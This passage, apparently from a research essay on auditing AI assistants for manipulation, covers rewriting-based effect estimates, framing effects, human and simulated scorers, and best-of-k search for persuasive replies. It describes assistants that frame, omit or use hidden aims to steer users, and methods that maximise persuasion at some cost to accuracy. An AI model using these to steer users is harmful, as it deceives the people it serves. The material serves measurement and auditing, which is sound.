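Even a paraphrase that keeps the facts right usually changes more than the feature under study. A model that removes a loss-framed opening may also shorten the reply, correct its grammar and make its tone warmer. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed a way to deal with this in *RATE*. They wanted to measure how much a given feature of a reply raises or lowers its score from a reward model, which is a model trained to predict a score for a reply.

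Their solution is to rewrite twice. Let *y* be a reply that has the feature, Re(y, 0) the model's rewrite without it, and Re(Re(y, 0), 1) a second rewrite that puts it back. With R as the score, the estimated effect of the feature is the average over many replies of

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

The comparison no longer includes the original. The rewriting model produced both remaining texts, so both have its tidy grammar and usual tone.

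To test this, Reber and colleagues needed a feature whose true effect they knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite, which started with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. Over the whole collection, the estimate from double rewriting stayed close to zero however many typos the researchers added, while the estimate from single rewriting moved further from zero as they added more. Two rounds of rewriting for 25,000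 reviews cost about $60.

The same design would work with human readers. In an invented example, 62% of readers keep the subscription after the original reply, 41% after a rewrite without the loss-framed opening, and 55% after a second rewrite that restores it. The opening's effect appears to be 21 points if we compare the original with the first rewrite, but 14 if we compare the two rewrites. The other 7 points come from whatever else the model changed.

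Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average under two conditions. The rewriting model's side effects must be the same whether it adds or removes the feature, and they must add to the score separately, without changing the effect of the feature itself. The first condition is doubtful for persuasive writing. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, asked models to rewrite short texts to sound more or less persuasive while keeping roughly the same length. The models tended to write less when making a text less persuasive and a little more when making it more persuasive. A length difference that depends on the direction of the rewrite does not cancel out, so its effect on the score is wrongly included in the estimated effect of persuasive wording.

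Double rewriting also gives an average over many replies. The side effects of the two rewrites can differ in any single reply, so the method is better for finding out whether an assistant's loss-framed openings influence readers in general than for judging one reply that a customer complained about.

### Scoring one version against another

Pauli and colleagues used their rewrites to measure how persuasive a text sounds. Their dataset, Persuasive-Pairs, has 2,697 pairs, each made up of a short text from news, debates or conversations and a rewrite by GPT-4, LLaMA 3 or Mixtral. Three people judged which text in each pair used more persuasive language and whether the difference was marginal, moderate or heavy. Each judgment gives a score from −3 to 3, with no zero because the researchers wanted judges to choose even when the texts were hard to tell apart. Agreement among the judges was 0.61,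 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The researchers had judges compare two texts because people find this easier than rating one. However, each score measures only the difference between the two texts, so a moderate difference could separate a bland text from a mild one or a pushy text from a ruthless one. The judges rated style, so their scores do not measure whether the texts changed anyone's mind. The researchers also did not check whether the rewrites contained anything made up.

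When the researchers told models only to paraphrase, with no mention of persuasion, the rewrites were less persuasive than the originals. For LLaMA 3, human judges put the average difference at 1.13 points. Some loss is unsurprising because the originals came from sources chosen for their persuasive language. But a reply suspected of manipulation is also likely to use persuasive language, so it will tend to look pushy next to ordinary paraphrases. When the researchers told LLaMA 3 that it was a journalist at a tabloid magazine and again asked for a plain paraphrase, most of its rewrites scored as more persuasive than the originals. An auditor could therefore make the same reply look mild or aggressive by changing a line in the paraphrasing prompt. It seems sensible to use several prompts and publish them.

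Another approach is to find pairs that people have already written. Singh and colleagues searched company accounts on Twitter for two messages from the same account, posted no more than 45 days apart, with similar content and clearly different numbers of likes. This keeps the speaker, the audience and roughly the time the same. The search produced about 1.6 million pairs of various types. Models from 2024 were poor at picking the more popular message. GPT-4o was right 57% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, while a much smaller model trained on such pairs was right 77% to 81% of the time.

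Found pairs have real audiences, but nobody assigned the messages at random, and the researchers used a software measure of similarity to decide which ones counted as paraphrases. Pairs of the type they labelled paraphrases had to score above only 0.6, where identical texts score 1, so some probably differ in content. Likes also measure approval rather than influence. Rewriting on request, with a strict check on the facts, is the better method for judging manipulation, and current models make it easy.

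### The choice of frame is evidence

The most serious objection to the argument from invariance is that two replies can be equivalent in everything they state and still give the reader different information. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is. They are information equivalent if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them.

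A paraphrase can be logically equivalent to a reply without keeping its meaning. Whatever follows from "90% survive" also follows from "10% die", but Sher and McKenzie point out in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that a patient also learns which of these the doctor said. The doctor saying "90% survive" is not equivalent to the doctor saying "10% die".

Suppose that a patient has no idea whether this operation is safer than the usual treatment and gives it a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that doctors say "90% survive" 80% of the time when the operation is safer than usual, and 40% of the time when it is not. Otherwise they say "10% die". By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, the patient should then believe

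P(safer | "90% survive") = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67

P(safer | "10% die") = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.25

A patient who wants the operation only if it is probably the safer option should accept after the first sentence and refuse after the second. The death rate is 10% in both cases, and the patient has made no mistake. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the result holds as long as speakers are more likely to use a frame when the background condition is true.

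Speakers do tend to mention what is more plentiful than they expected. Sher and McKenzie had people roll a die six times and describe the outcome. The die had either one black side and five white ones or the reverse. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83% of those whose die had one black side reported how often black had come up, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. Listeners pick up on this. When people were given a full cup and an empty one and asked to pour water from one into the other and hand over "a half-empty cup", they were more likely to hand over the one that had started full than when they were asked for "a half-full cup".

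There is also evidence that skilled readers are more open to such effects. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 1,593 people on sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which states equality but makes boys the standard of comparison. They also tested how well each person could infer a speaker's beliefs from this kind of phrasing. In the first experiment, people who said the group used as the standard was naturally better at maths later answered 80% of the test questions correctly, against 70% for those who named the other group. This suggests that framing does not work only by defeating people's reasoning, since we would then expect people who reason better about language to resist it.

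McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that description invariance also assumes that a reader's goals always make one option best. If someone values a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact figure in mind, neither buying it at $15 nor refusing is an error. Some subscribers are surely in that position. If 25% of readers have settled reasons to keep the subscription and another 20% could reasonably go either way, the idealised figure is a range from 25% to 45%. The actual reply, at 62%, is still well above that range. The other two replies, at 45% and 36%, are both within it, so the difference between them no longer shows that anyone made an error.

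### What defenders of the comparison can answer

Experimenters can remove much of the leaked information. One way is to tell readers that a coin toss decided the wording. Random assignment already makes the frame worthless as evidence, as McKenzie and colleagues note, but readers who don't know about it will presumably interpret the message as they would in conversation. Another way is to state the background fact that the frame would otherwise hint at, for instance by adding to both versions that 85% of patients survive the usual treatment. In an experiment McKenzie and colleagues describe, people judged a basketball player who had either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. The framing effect was much smaller among those who knew a lot about basketball, and so presumably knew what was normal, but the same people were as affected as anyone by the framing of a medical treatment. If a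 difference remains after both precautions, it is hard to attribute to leaked information.

The objection is also limited in scope, because its best evidence concerns descriptions of a single proportion, such as a survival rate. In another well-known problem, people choose between a programme that will certainly save 200 of 600 lives and a gamble with the same average result. More of them take the gamble when the options are described in terms of deaths rather than lives saved. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established that leakage explains this effect.

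I think the strongest reply accepts that readers can reasonably treat the frame as evidence, but looks at how the speaker chose it. The patient's conclusion was sound because doctors' choice of words depended on how safe the operation was. Now suppose an assistant always says "90% survive" because its operator wants patients to agree. Its wording then doesn't depend on safety, so the probability should stay at 0.5. A patient who takes the assistant for an ordinary doctor will still move to 0.67. That patient reasons well, but from a false assumption about the speaker that benefits the speaker.

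A researcher can test for this by sampling the assistant's replies to cases where the operation is safer than the usual treatment and cases where it is riskier, keeping the survival rate at 90%, and counting how often the assistant uses each frame. If "90% survive" is equally common in both sets of cases, the frame carries no information about which treatment is safer, even if patients infer something from it.

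However, the gap score would not reveal the problem. An idealised reader has the same information as the real one, so if the real reader knows nothing about the assistant's habits, the idealised reader would also move to 0.67. The false reply about doubled prices scored so well earlier because of the same weakness. To catch the problem, the researcher has to give the idealised reader knowledge that the real reader lacks about how the speaker chooses its words. But then the comparison measures what the speaker concealed as well as how readers think.

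### What every paraphrase has in common

Some framing effects depend on what a message leaves out. In the problem about 600 lives, the safe option reads "200 people will be saved" and does not mention the other 400. McKenzie and colleagues report that the framing effect disappeared when Anton Kühberger spelled out what would happen to both groups in a 1995 study. Under the strict list of facts described above, the completed sentence would not count as a paraphrase, because it states something that readers of the original had to infer.

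Omission is harder to deal with when the reader cannot supply the missing information. Suppose the company also offers a cheaper plan that would suit most of its users, and the assistant does not mention it. Every faithful paraphrase leaves it out too. Real readers might keep the subscription 52% of the time after the reply and 51% after the best of its paraphrases, so the reply has an excess of 0.01. If mentioning the cheaper plan would lower the figure to 20%, the comparison misses the omission's effect of 32 percentage points. Using an idealised reader does not help, because that reader does not know about the plan either.

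Choosing which facts to include raises the same difficulty, even when nothing is hidden. Singh and colleagues kept a separate category for pairs of messages that draw on the same web page but highlight different aspects. Their example is two iPhone advertisements, "You will lose power before it will", about the battery, and "Hollywood in your pocket", about the camera. Neither advertisement paraphrases the other. An assistant that knows ten facts about a subscription and has room for three can choose among 120 combinations, and paraphrases of its reply cover only one of them.

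The choice of topic is even harder to change by paraphrasing. A user who asks whether to cancel a streaming subscription may get a cheerful account of next month's new films, and a hundred careful paraphrases of that answer would all still be about films.

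## Measuring how each candidate reply affects the reader

To compare sampled replies or paraphrases, an auditor needs a figure for each one's effect on readers. The figures in the subscription example were invented. A real audit needs a scorer, which is a method for assigning each candidate an effect. Researchers can run randomised experiments with people, train a reward model on past conversations, or have a language model play the reader. Only the experiments measure what people do, but they are by far the most expensive. The other two methods only predict the effect, but they can score thousands of candidates in an afternoon.

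### Randomised experiments with people

In an experiment, a program randomly assigns each reader one of the candidate replies. The researchers then calculate the average outcome for each reply, along with a standard error that shows how far chance alone is likely to have moved that average. A control group sees something unrelated, which shows what readers' opinions would have been without any of the replies.

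*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) used this design to compare whole models rather than single messages. In the first of its two experiments, 12,988 people either chatted with one of four models, which argued for a set position on one of two political issues, or were in a comparison group. Most of the comparison group watched an unrelated video, but some people on one issue saw a human campaign advertisement instead. Everyone then rated their agreement with a policy on a five-point scale, which the researchers reduced to support or no support. To make the estimates more precise, the researchers used answers people had given beforehand to adjust for some of the differences between them.

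On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support by 22.4 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 20.9, GPT-4.1 by 19.0 and Grok 4 by 18.8. Each figure has a standard error of 1.3 or 1.4 points, so Claude's lead over Gemini could easily be due to chance. On the minimum wage, Grok was the least persuasive on the five-point scale but beat GPT-4.1 on the simpler measure. Even with thousands of people per issue, the order of the four models remained partly uncertain, and ranking a set of alternative replies would be harder because there may be 50 of them.

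### How many readers it takes

The number of readers each message needs follows from a standard formula. Let σ be the standard deviation of readers' attitudes and δ the smallest difference worth detecting:

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of size δ if it exists. If attitudes on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a one-point difference between two messages takes about 9,800 readers per message. Scoring fifty candidates for a single reply would therefore take 490,000 readers and cost $490,000 at an assumed $1 per reader.

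Asking readers for their attitude beforehand lowers the number of readers needed, because much of the spread in later answers was there from the start. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of ρ, the number is multiplied by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.8 would bring 9,800 down to about 3,500. The reduction may be smaller in practice. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) measured beliefs before and after 1,035 conversations with an AI assistant, and the changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points. An experiment that simply compared changes with that spread would still need about 7,600 readers per message.

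Large differences take far fewer readers to detect. With a yes-or-no outcome, it takes about 55 readers per reply to tell the 62% reply about the subscription from the 36% one, and about 460 per reply to tell 45% from 36%. Human testing is therefore practical for catching a reply that is much more effective than its alternatives, but it requires too many readers when the candidates are close paraphrases that differ by a point or two.

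### What an average hides

The result is an average over readers, and people can respond very differently to the same kind of message. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people to report their belief after every message from an AI persuader. A clustering program sorted 84 of these records into two groups. The 44 people in one group moved by about 4 points out of 100 on average. The 40 people in the other moved by about 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back. The average across all 84 people was about 23 points, which is far from the average of either group.

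A reply that shifts every reader slightly can have the same average effect as one that leaves most readers unchanged and shifts a few a lot, and the difference matters for judging manipulation. Reporting the spread of changes as well as the mean would help distinguish the two, but it requires even more readers. When the question is asked also matters, because some people drift back toward their earlier answers within a single conversation. Moore and colleagues also warn that asking repeatedly can change the answers, for instance by encouraging people to stay consistent.

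A measured effect is also specific to the people and the decision tested. Akbulut and colleagues ran their experiments in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. An auditor of a subscription assistant would ideally test its actual customers and record whether they cancel, since a stated intention to keep paying only roughly predicts what someone will do.

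### Why the apparent winner is partly lucky

Suppose a researcher tests 20 equally effective messages on 200 readers each. If readers' scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, each message's average score has a standard error of 25/√200, or about 1.8 points. The highest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring message will on average score about 3.3 points above the mean of all 20. Choosing a message for its high score also selects for good luck, which inflates the score.

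The excess has the same problem at the other end, because it subtracts the lowest gap score in the set, which by chance will be about 3.3 points below the average. Even if the researcher chose the actual reply before the test began, that reply will seem to have an excess of about 3.3 points, and the highest-scoring message will seem to have one of 6.6, although the true excess of every message is zero. Adding more candidates increases this error unless the number of readers per candidate also rises.

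To fix this, an auditor could use the first round only to find the lowest-scoring alternative, then show that message and the actual reply to 2,000 new readers each. The luck that put the alternative at the bottom does not carry over to the new readers, so the new difference is right on average, with a standard error of about 0.8 points. The auditor has to leave the first-round results out of the final estimate because they would bring back some of that luck.

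Retesting corrects the estimated effect of the chosen message, but it doesn't correct a wrong choice. If the true effects of the 20 messages vary with a standard deviation of one point, the first-round winner will appear to lead by about 3.8 points but will lead by only 0.9 when retested. The message that is truly best leads by about 1.9, and the first round often misses it. The first round will also often miss the message with the lowest true gap score. The baseline will then be too high, so the retested excess will tend to be too small. Underestimating the excess is a better error than overestimating it for an auditor who may go on to accuse a company of manipulation.

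### Reward models trained on past conversations

Experiments like these record what people read and how much their beliefs changed. A reward model can learn from these records to predict the change from the text. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict belief change at each turn. Such a model takes a conversation and a candidate reply and estimates how much the reply would change a reader's beliefs, so no new reader has to see the reply.

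Besides being cheaper than small experiments, a reward model pools evidence from similar messages, which can average out much of the chance variation in individual readers' answers. A small experiment treats each message separately, so testing one message on 200 readers reveals little about the next.

Its errors, however, are harder to remove. Some come from how the record was produced. A reader who is already open to changing their mind may draw longer and friendlier replies from the assistant, and the model may then learn to score long, friendly replies highly. Other errors come from using the model on cases unlike its training data. A model trained on political arguments has few examples of people deciding whether to cancel a streaming service, but it will still return a confident-looking score. Reward models' scores also change with incidental details, such as the typos in Reber and colleagues'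 film reviews.

Only people can supply the new data needed to test the top-scoring reply. Scoring it again does not help, because the reward model will make the same mistake each time. Drawing more candidates does not help either, because some will happen to have whatever quality the model overrates. A sensible approach is to use the reward model to narrow hundreds of candidates down to a few, then measure those few in an experiment. This leaves out any candidate that the model wrongly discards, so the experiment should also include a few chosen at random.

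### Language models that play the reader

A researcher without a record of past conversations can tell another language model to respond as a reader would, then ask for its opinion before and after showing it the candidate reply. This method is popular because it needs neither participants nor training data. It is also used to train models to persuade. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes training a small model to persuade a fixed copy of Qwen3-14B.

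Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, had one model argue for 475 claims to another, whose instructions told it to act as a fully rational agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The receiver, usually Llama-3.1-8B, gave its support for each claim on a scale from 1 to 7. They then kept the same persuader, DeepSeek-R1, and changed the receiver:

| Receiver | Average gain after one round | After three rounds |
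|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |

In a single round, the same persuader appears more than six times as effective with Mistral as with Llama. The ranking of the receivers also changes with the number of rounds, since Llama moves less than Qwen after one round but more after three. If an auditor used only one of these receivers, the result would depend on the choice of receiver as much as on the reply.

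Cheng and You checked their Llama receiver with 45 participants on the crowd-working site Prolific, who read 149 transcripts and judged whether the receiver had changed its opinion in a reasonable direction. They said yes 77% of the time for the first round and 85% for the third. This shows that the responses look plausible, but not that people who read the same arguments would have changed their opinions by the same amount, since the participants judged the receiver's change of opinion and did not report their own.

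Moore and colleagues tried a harsher test, replacing the persuader with a program that only repeated "This proposition is true" (or "false"), followed by the proposition. An ordinary language model playing the reader moved about 8 points further in response to this than to arguments by GPT-5. On whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, the simulated reader's belief rose from 3% to 92% after bare repetition, and hardly moved after GPT-5's arguments. When the researchers used this reader to rank six persuaders, the repeating program came second, ahead of four frontier models. The test depends on the assumption that repetition would not work on people, which seems safe for a jump as large as 3% to 92%.

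Moore and colleagues' alternative is a simulated reader built around a small network of linked beliefs, which a program updates by fixed rules after each message. The repeating program came last with this reader. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, rated the reader's behaviour about as human-like as that of real participants (81 points against 80), while the ordinary simulated reader scored 65. Despite this higher rating, the network reader was barely better at predicting the final beliefs of particular people who had started from similar positions. Its average error was 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.145 for the ordinary reader.

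### How well the predictions match people

A more direct check uses arguments whose effect on someone is already known. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, took 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their view. In each pair, one reply was marked and the other was not. Eight models, playing the original poster, judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, while random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Some of these errors may come from the data, since a poster may never have read the unmarked reply. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the people, so averaging the judgments of several models would not remove the errors they share.

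The models also responded to different features of the text than people did. People were more likely to change their minds after replies that brought in new material and used assertive words. Replies that stayed close to the original post worked better on the models, and assertive words had no reliable effect. That insensitivity to assertive words is a serious defect in a scorer for paraphrases, because tone may be one of the few things that vary between them. If an assistant steers its users by sounding certain, a simulated reader could give the certain version and the plain version the same score.

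Shen and colleagues tested whether language models could predict the effect of the kind of advice a manipulation audit would cover. Participants asked GPT-4o an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and talked with it for five to ten turns. In some conditions the assistant had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, such as the claim that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. Four language models then read each transcript and the first rating, and predicted the second rating.

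The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, well above chance. The typical error (root mean square) was 20 to 22 points. The changes themselves had a standard deviation of about 22, so guessing the average change every time would have been almost as accurate. These figures may understate how well a scorer could rank replies, because it only has to predict a reply's average effect, not its effect on each individual. But they probably overstate how well it could score a candidate nobody has read yet, because the models could read what the participants wrote back, including any sign that they were changing their minds.

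Both models' predictions were also slightly biased. On average, GPT-4o underestimated the change by 1.3 points and Llama-3.1-70B overestimated it by 2.8 points. A constant bias would cancel out when an auditor compares two replies, but Llama's bias was not constant. Its predictions were worse, and too high, when the assistant had a harmful aim, so it would exaggerate the difference between a manipulative reply and an honest one.

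Like Akbulut and colleagues, Shen and colleagues found that signs of manipulation in a text poorly predict its effect. They used prompts from four earlier projects to score qualities such as deception, truthfulness and manipulative tactics. Of the nine resulting scores, only a general persuasiveness rating correlated reliably with how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was just 0.14.

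### The response that nobody can observe

Experiments, reward models and simulated readers all estimate how far a reply moves a real reader's belief or behaviour. Even if these estimates were perfect, the gap score would also require the response of an idealised reader, which can't be measured because no such reader exists. Comparing faithful paraphrases avoids this problem, but when sampled replies give different facts, the auditor has to assume how an idealised reader would respond.

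An auditor could ask a language model to act as the idealised reader, as the instructions in Cheng and You's experiment seem to do. But the differences among the three receivers in the table show that such instructions settle little. Rational readers with different starting beliefs can change their beliefs by different amounts, but the auditor still would not know which of the three receivers to trust.

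Another option is to find a situation in which people reason unusually well. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the original questions again. In the study, 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six language models, most about policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls and the rest about travel. Across 65 proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction after the policy chats as it had after deliberation, a pattern that did not appear after the travel chats. Deliberation had also brought participants' opinions closer together, which the policy chats did not do.

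The deliberating citizen stands in for the idealised reader, but differs in one large way because they learn things that the reply never mentioned. This would expose an assistant that conceals a cheaper plan, which the gap score as defined here cannot do. But a difference between the two groups may then come from missing information rather than poor reasoning. Hewitt and colleagues add that opinions can move in the same direction for different reasons, and that an assistant may sometimes inform people better than a deliberative poll does. The comparison also works at the level of a policy proposal, and nobody has held a deliberative poll on whether a particular customer should keep a subscription.

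An experimenter could instead design a task with a known right answer. Participants might receive a fictional budget and a stated payment for each film they watch, so that simple arithmetic shows who should keep the subscription. The experimenter then knows the idealised response of every participant, provided that they care only about the payments, but real customers have goals that no experimenter set.

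The 62% reply's excess of 26 points depends on the assumption that an idealised reader would keep the subscription 30% of the time after any of the replies. If the true figure after that reply were 50%, its gap score would fall to 12 points and its excess to 6. Testing another 10,000 readers would make the 62% and 36% figures more precise, but would not show whether 30% or 50% is right for the idealised reader.

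## Searching for the most persuasive reply

A researcher with a scorer can also use it to search for the most persuasive reply an assistant could have sent. The search looks for a single reply at one extreme of the alternative set, while samples and paraphrases represent the set by including many of its members.

Searching for the most persuasive reply can help show how much harder the assistant could have pushed. Suppose 62% of readers keep the subscription after the actual reply. If the most persuasive reply found would raise that to 85%, the assistant had plenty of room to push harder, but if it would raise it only to 63%, there may have been little. The search also imitates what a company would do if it wanted its assistant to persuade people. It can't supply the baseline for the excess, which depends on the reply with the lowest gap score.

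### Choosing the best of 12 or 20 replies

The largest test comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue for set positions on 707 political issues. Across three experiments, 42,357 adults in Britain took part a total of 76,977 times. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged between two and ten messages with a model, and rated the policy again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average final rating between participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

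The reward model described in the previous section learned from conversations in the first experiment. The researchers made several training examples from each conversation by cutting it off after each turn. From each partial conversation, the model learned to predict the persuasive effect by the end of the full one. It also had to predict the participant's next message and later ratings of the conversation, which made it less likely to learn quirks of the training data.

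In the later experiments, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies to each message from the participant, or 20 in the third experiment. The reward model scored them during the conversation, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. Conversations lasted seven turns on average, so a typical one involved 84 candidates, or 140 in the third experiment.

The table shows the effect on opinion, in points out of 100, with and without this selection.

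| Persuading model | Candidates per turn | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 5.93 | 8.97 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12 | 7.64 | 9.76 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.62 | 8.89 |
| Grok 3 | 20 | 9.05 | 9.66 |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 | 11.78 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.76 | 12.74 |

The two Llama models are open, so anyone can download and modify them. Selection added 2.32 points to their average effect of 7.3, and made the smaller one about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.59 points. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance.

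Selection made much less difference for frontier models, the most capable ones from the leading companies. Across the second and third experiments, it added 0.63 points to an average effect of 9.8. In the second experiment, with 12 candidates per turn, these models showed no gain (−0.08, with a standard error of 0.49). In the third, with 20 candidates, they gained 0.80 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that frontier models may give more consistent answers because of the training they receive from their developers. The reward model would then have less varied replies to choose from. This fits the earlier finding that training a model as an assistant sharply reduces the number of likely continuations. But the reward model may also have been worse at telling good replies from bad ones when a frontier model wrote them.

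### How the gain grows with the number of candidates

A simple approximation separates these two explanations. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, r the correlation between the scorer's ratings and those effects, and m_k the average value of the highest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution. If ratings and effects are both roughly normal, then choosing the candidate with the highest rating improves on a random candidate by about

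gain ≈ s × r × m_k

The top candidate's rating is on average m_k standard deviations above the mean, where m_k is 1.63 for 12 candidates, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. Part of that lead is error in the rating, so the candidate's true effect is only r times as many standard deviations above the mean. In the earlier example of 20 messages tested on 200 readers each, s was 1 point and r was about 0.49, which gives the 0.9-point lead that remained on retesting.

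The open models gained 2.32 points with 12 candidates, so s × r was about 1.42. The experiment does not reveal s and r separately. If r was 0.5, s must have been about 2.8 points, and the formula then predicts the following gains:

| Candidates | m_k | Gain with r = 0.5 | Gain with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.63 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.6 | 7.1 |

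Drawing eight times as many candidates raises the gain by only about half. Improving the scorer's correlation from 0.5 to 0.77 would raise it about as much with no extra candidates.

For the frontier models in the third experiment, a gain of 0.80 with 20 candidates gives an s × r of about 0.43, less than a third of the figure for the open models. Their candidates varied less, the scorer was less accurate, or both. To find out which, someone would have to show people a random selection of the candidates and measure how much their effects vary.

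This calculation treats a whole conversation as one choice, although the reward model picked a reply at every turn. If the gain built up evenly over seven turns, each choice contributed about 0.33 points, and s × r for a single reply was about 0.2. A program that repeatedly picks the better reply can therefore have a measurable effect, even when the replies differ too little for any affordable experiment to rank them.

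The assumption of normality matters most at the extremes. Suppose an assistant gives nearly the same answer 99% of the time and a very frightening one 1% of the time. A set of 12 candidates includes the frightening answer 11% of the time and a set of 100 includes it 63% of the time, so the gain would grow much faster with k than the formula predicts. The next section discusses coverage, which is how often a sample includes such a reply. The winning reply's score also overstates its effect, for the reasons in the previous section.

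### What the reward model could not choose

Hackenburg and colleagues call their result for selection a likely lower bound, because all the candidates at a given turn came from the same prompt. At the start of each conversation, a program picked one of eight prompts at random. One simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The others recommended strategies such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or "deep canvassing", which means drawing out and acknowledging the person's views before arguing. When the program had picked the storytelling prompt, for example, the reward model had 12 stories to choose from and could not choose a list of facts instead.

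The most persuasive prompt, the information prompt, was an instruction to present facts and evidence, especially facts the person was unlikely to know. It moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Storytelling did no better than the basic prompt, while moral appeals did 0.78 points worse and deep canvassing 1.53 points worse. The information prompt beat the average of all eight prompts by about 2 points, nearly as much as the open models gained from choosing among 12 candidates. Pooling candidates from several prompts would give the reward model more variety to choose from, which would help if it scored replies using the better strategy higher.

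The researchers had GPT-4o count the checkable factual claims in each conversation and checked its counts against those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Using the reward model to choose replies raised the number of claims in the open models' conversations by 1.15. If the same rate applies, the extra claims account for about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain, and most of the gain would have come from other qualities of the chosen replies.

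Selection also reduced the open models' accuracy. The share of their claims that a fact-checking model rated accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points. The information prompt reduced accuracy much more in some models. In the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with that prompt, compared with 78% with the other prompts.

The evidence suggests that the false claims did not make the replies more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information in some conversations, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points compared with the ordinary information prompt, but it became no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the study with several universities. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests another explanation, that a model making more and more claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material.

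False claims are a problem for a search even if they don't make a reply more persuasive. The reward model's task didn't penalise them, so the winning reply may break the rule that a candidate must be true. A researcher who wants a winner that follows this rule has to check the candidates before choosing among them, because checking only the winner could leave the search with no result.

### Combining everything that worked

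Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive a model would be if someone combined the best model, prompt, training method and use of personal information. They used a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the opinion change for each combination. In the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, opinion had actually moved 15.9 points relative to the control group, compared with 9.4 in the average conversation. Among people who had disagreed with the position at the start, it had moved 26.1 points, compared with 15.2.

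The researchers used out-of-fold predictions to choose the 500 conversations, because picking those in which people changed their minds most would also have selected for luck. They split the data into parts and predicted the results in each part with a forest trained only on the others, so a conversation's own result had no influence on whether it was among the 500. The average over these 500 people is still somewhat uncertain. Its standard error would be about one point if individual changes were as spread out as in the experiment by Shen and colleagues, where the standard deviation was 22 points.

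The researchers call this the effect of a "maximal-persuasion" AI, but it is the maximum only among the combinations they tried. The forest ranked types of conversation, not individual replies, so some replies within the best combination were presumably much more persuasive than others. All the models date from May 2025 or earlier.

The 500 conversations contained an average of 22.5 checkable claims each, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. The 500 therefore had nearly seven inaccurate claims each, compared with about one in the average conversation. A study of manipulation that admitted only true replies would probably have to discard most of the conversations behind the 15.9-point figure.

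### Searching by revision

Best-of-k selection can only choose among the replies a model writes. Another approach is to revise one message repeatedly, using each version's score to guide the next. Paul Dütting, Safwan Hossain and colleagues tried this on advertising in *Information Design With Large Language Models* and worked out mathematically when the search is likely to succeed.

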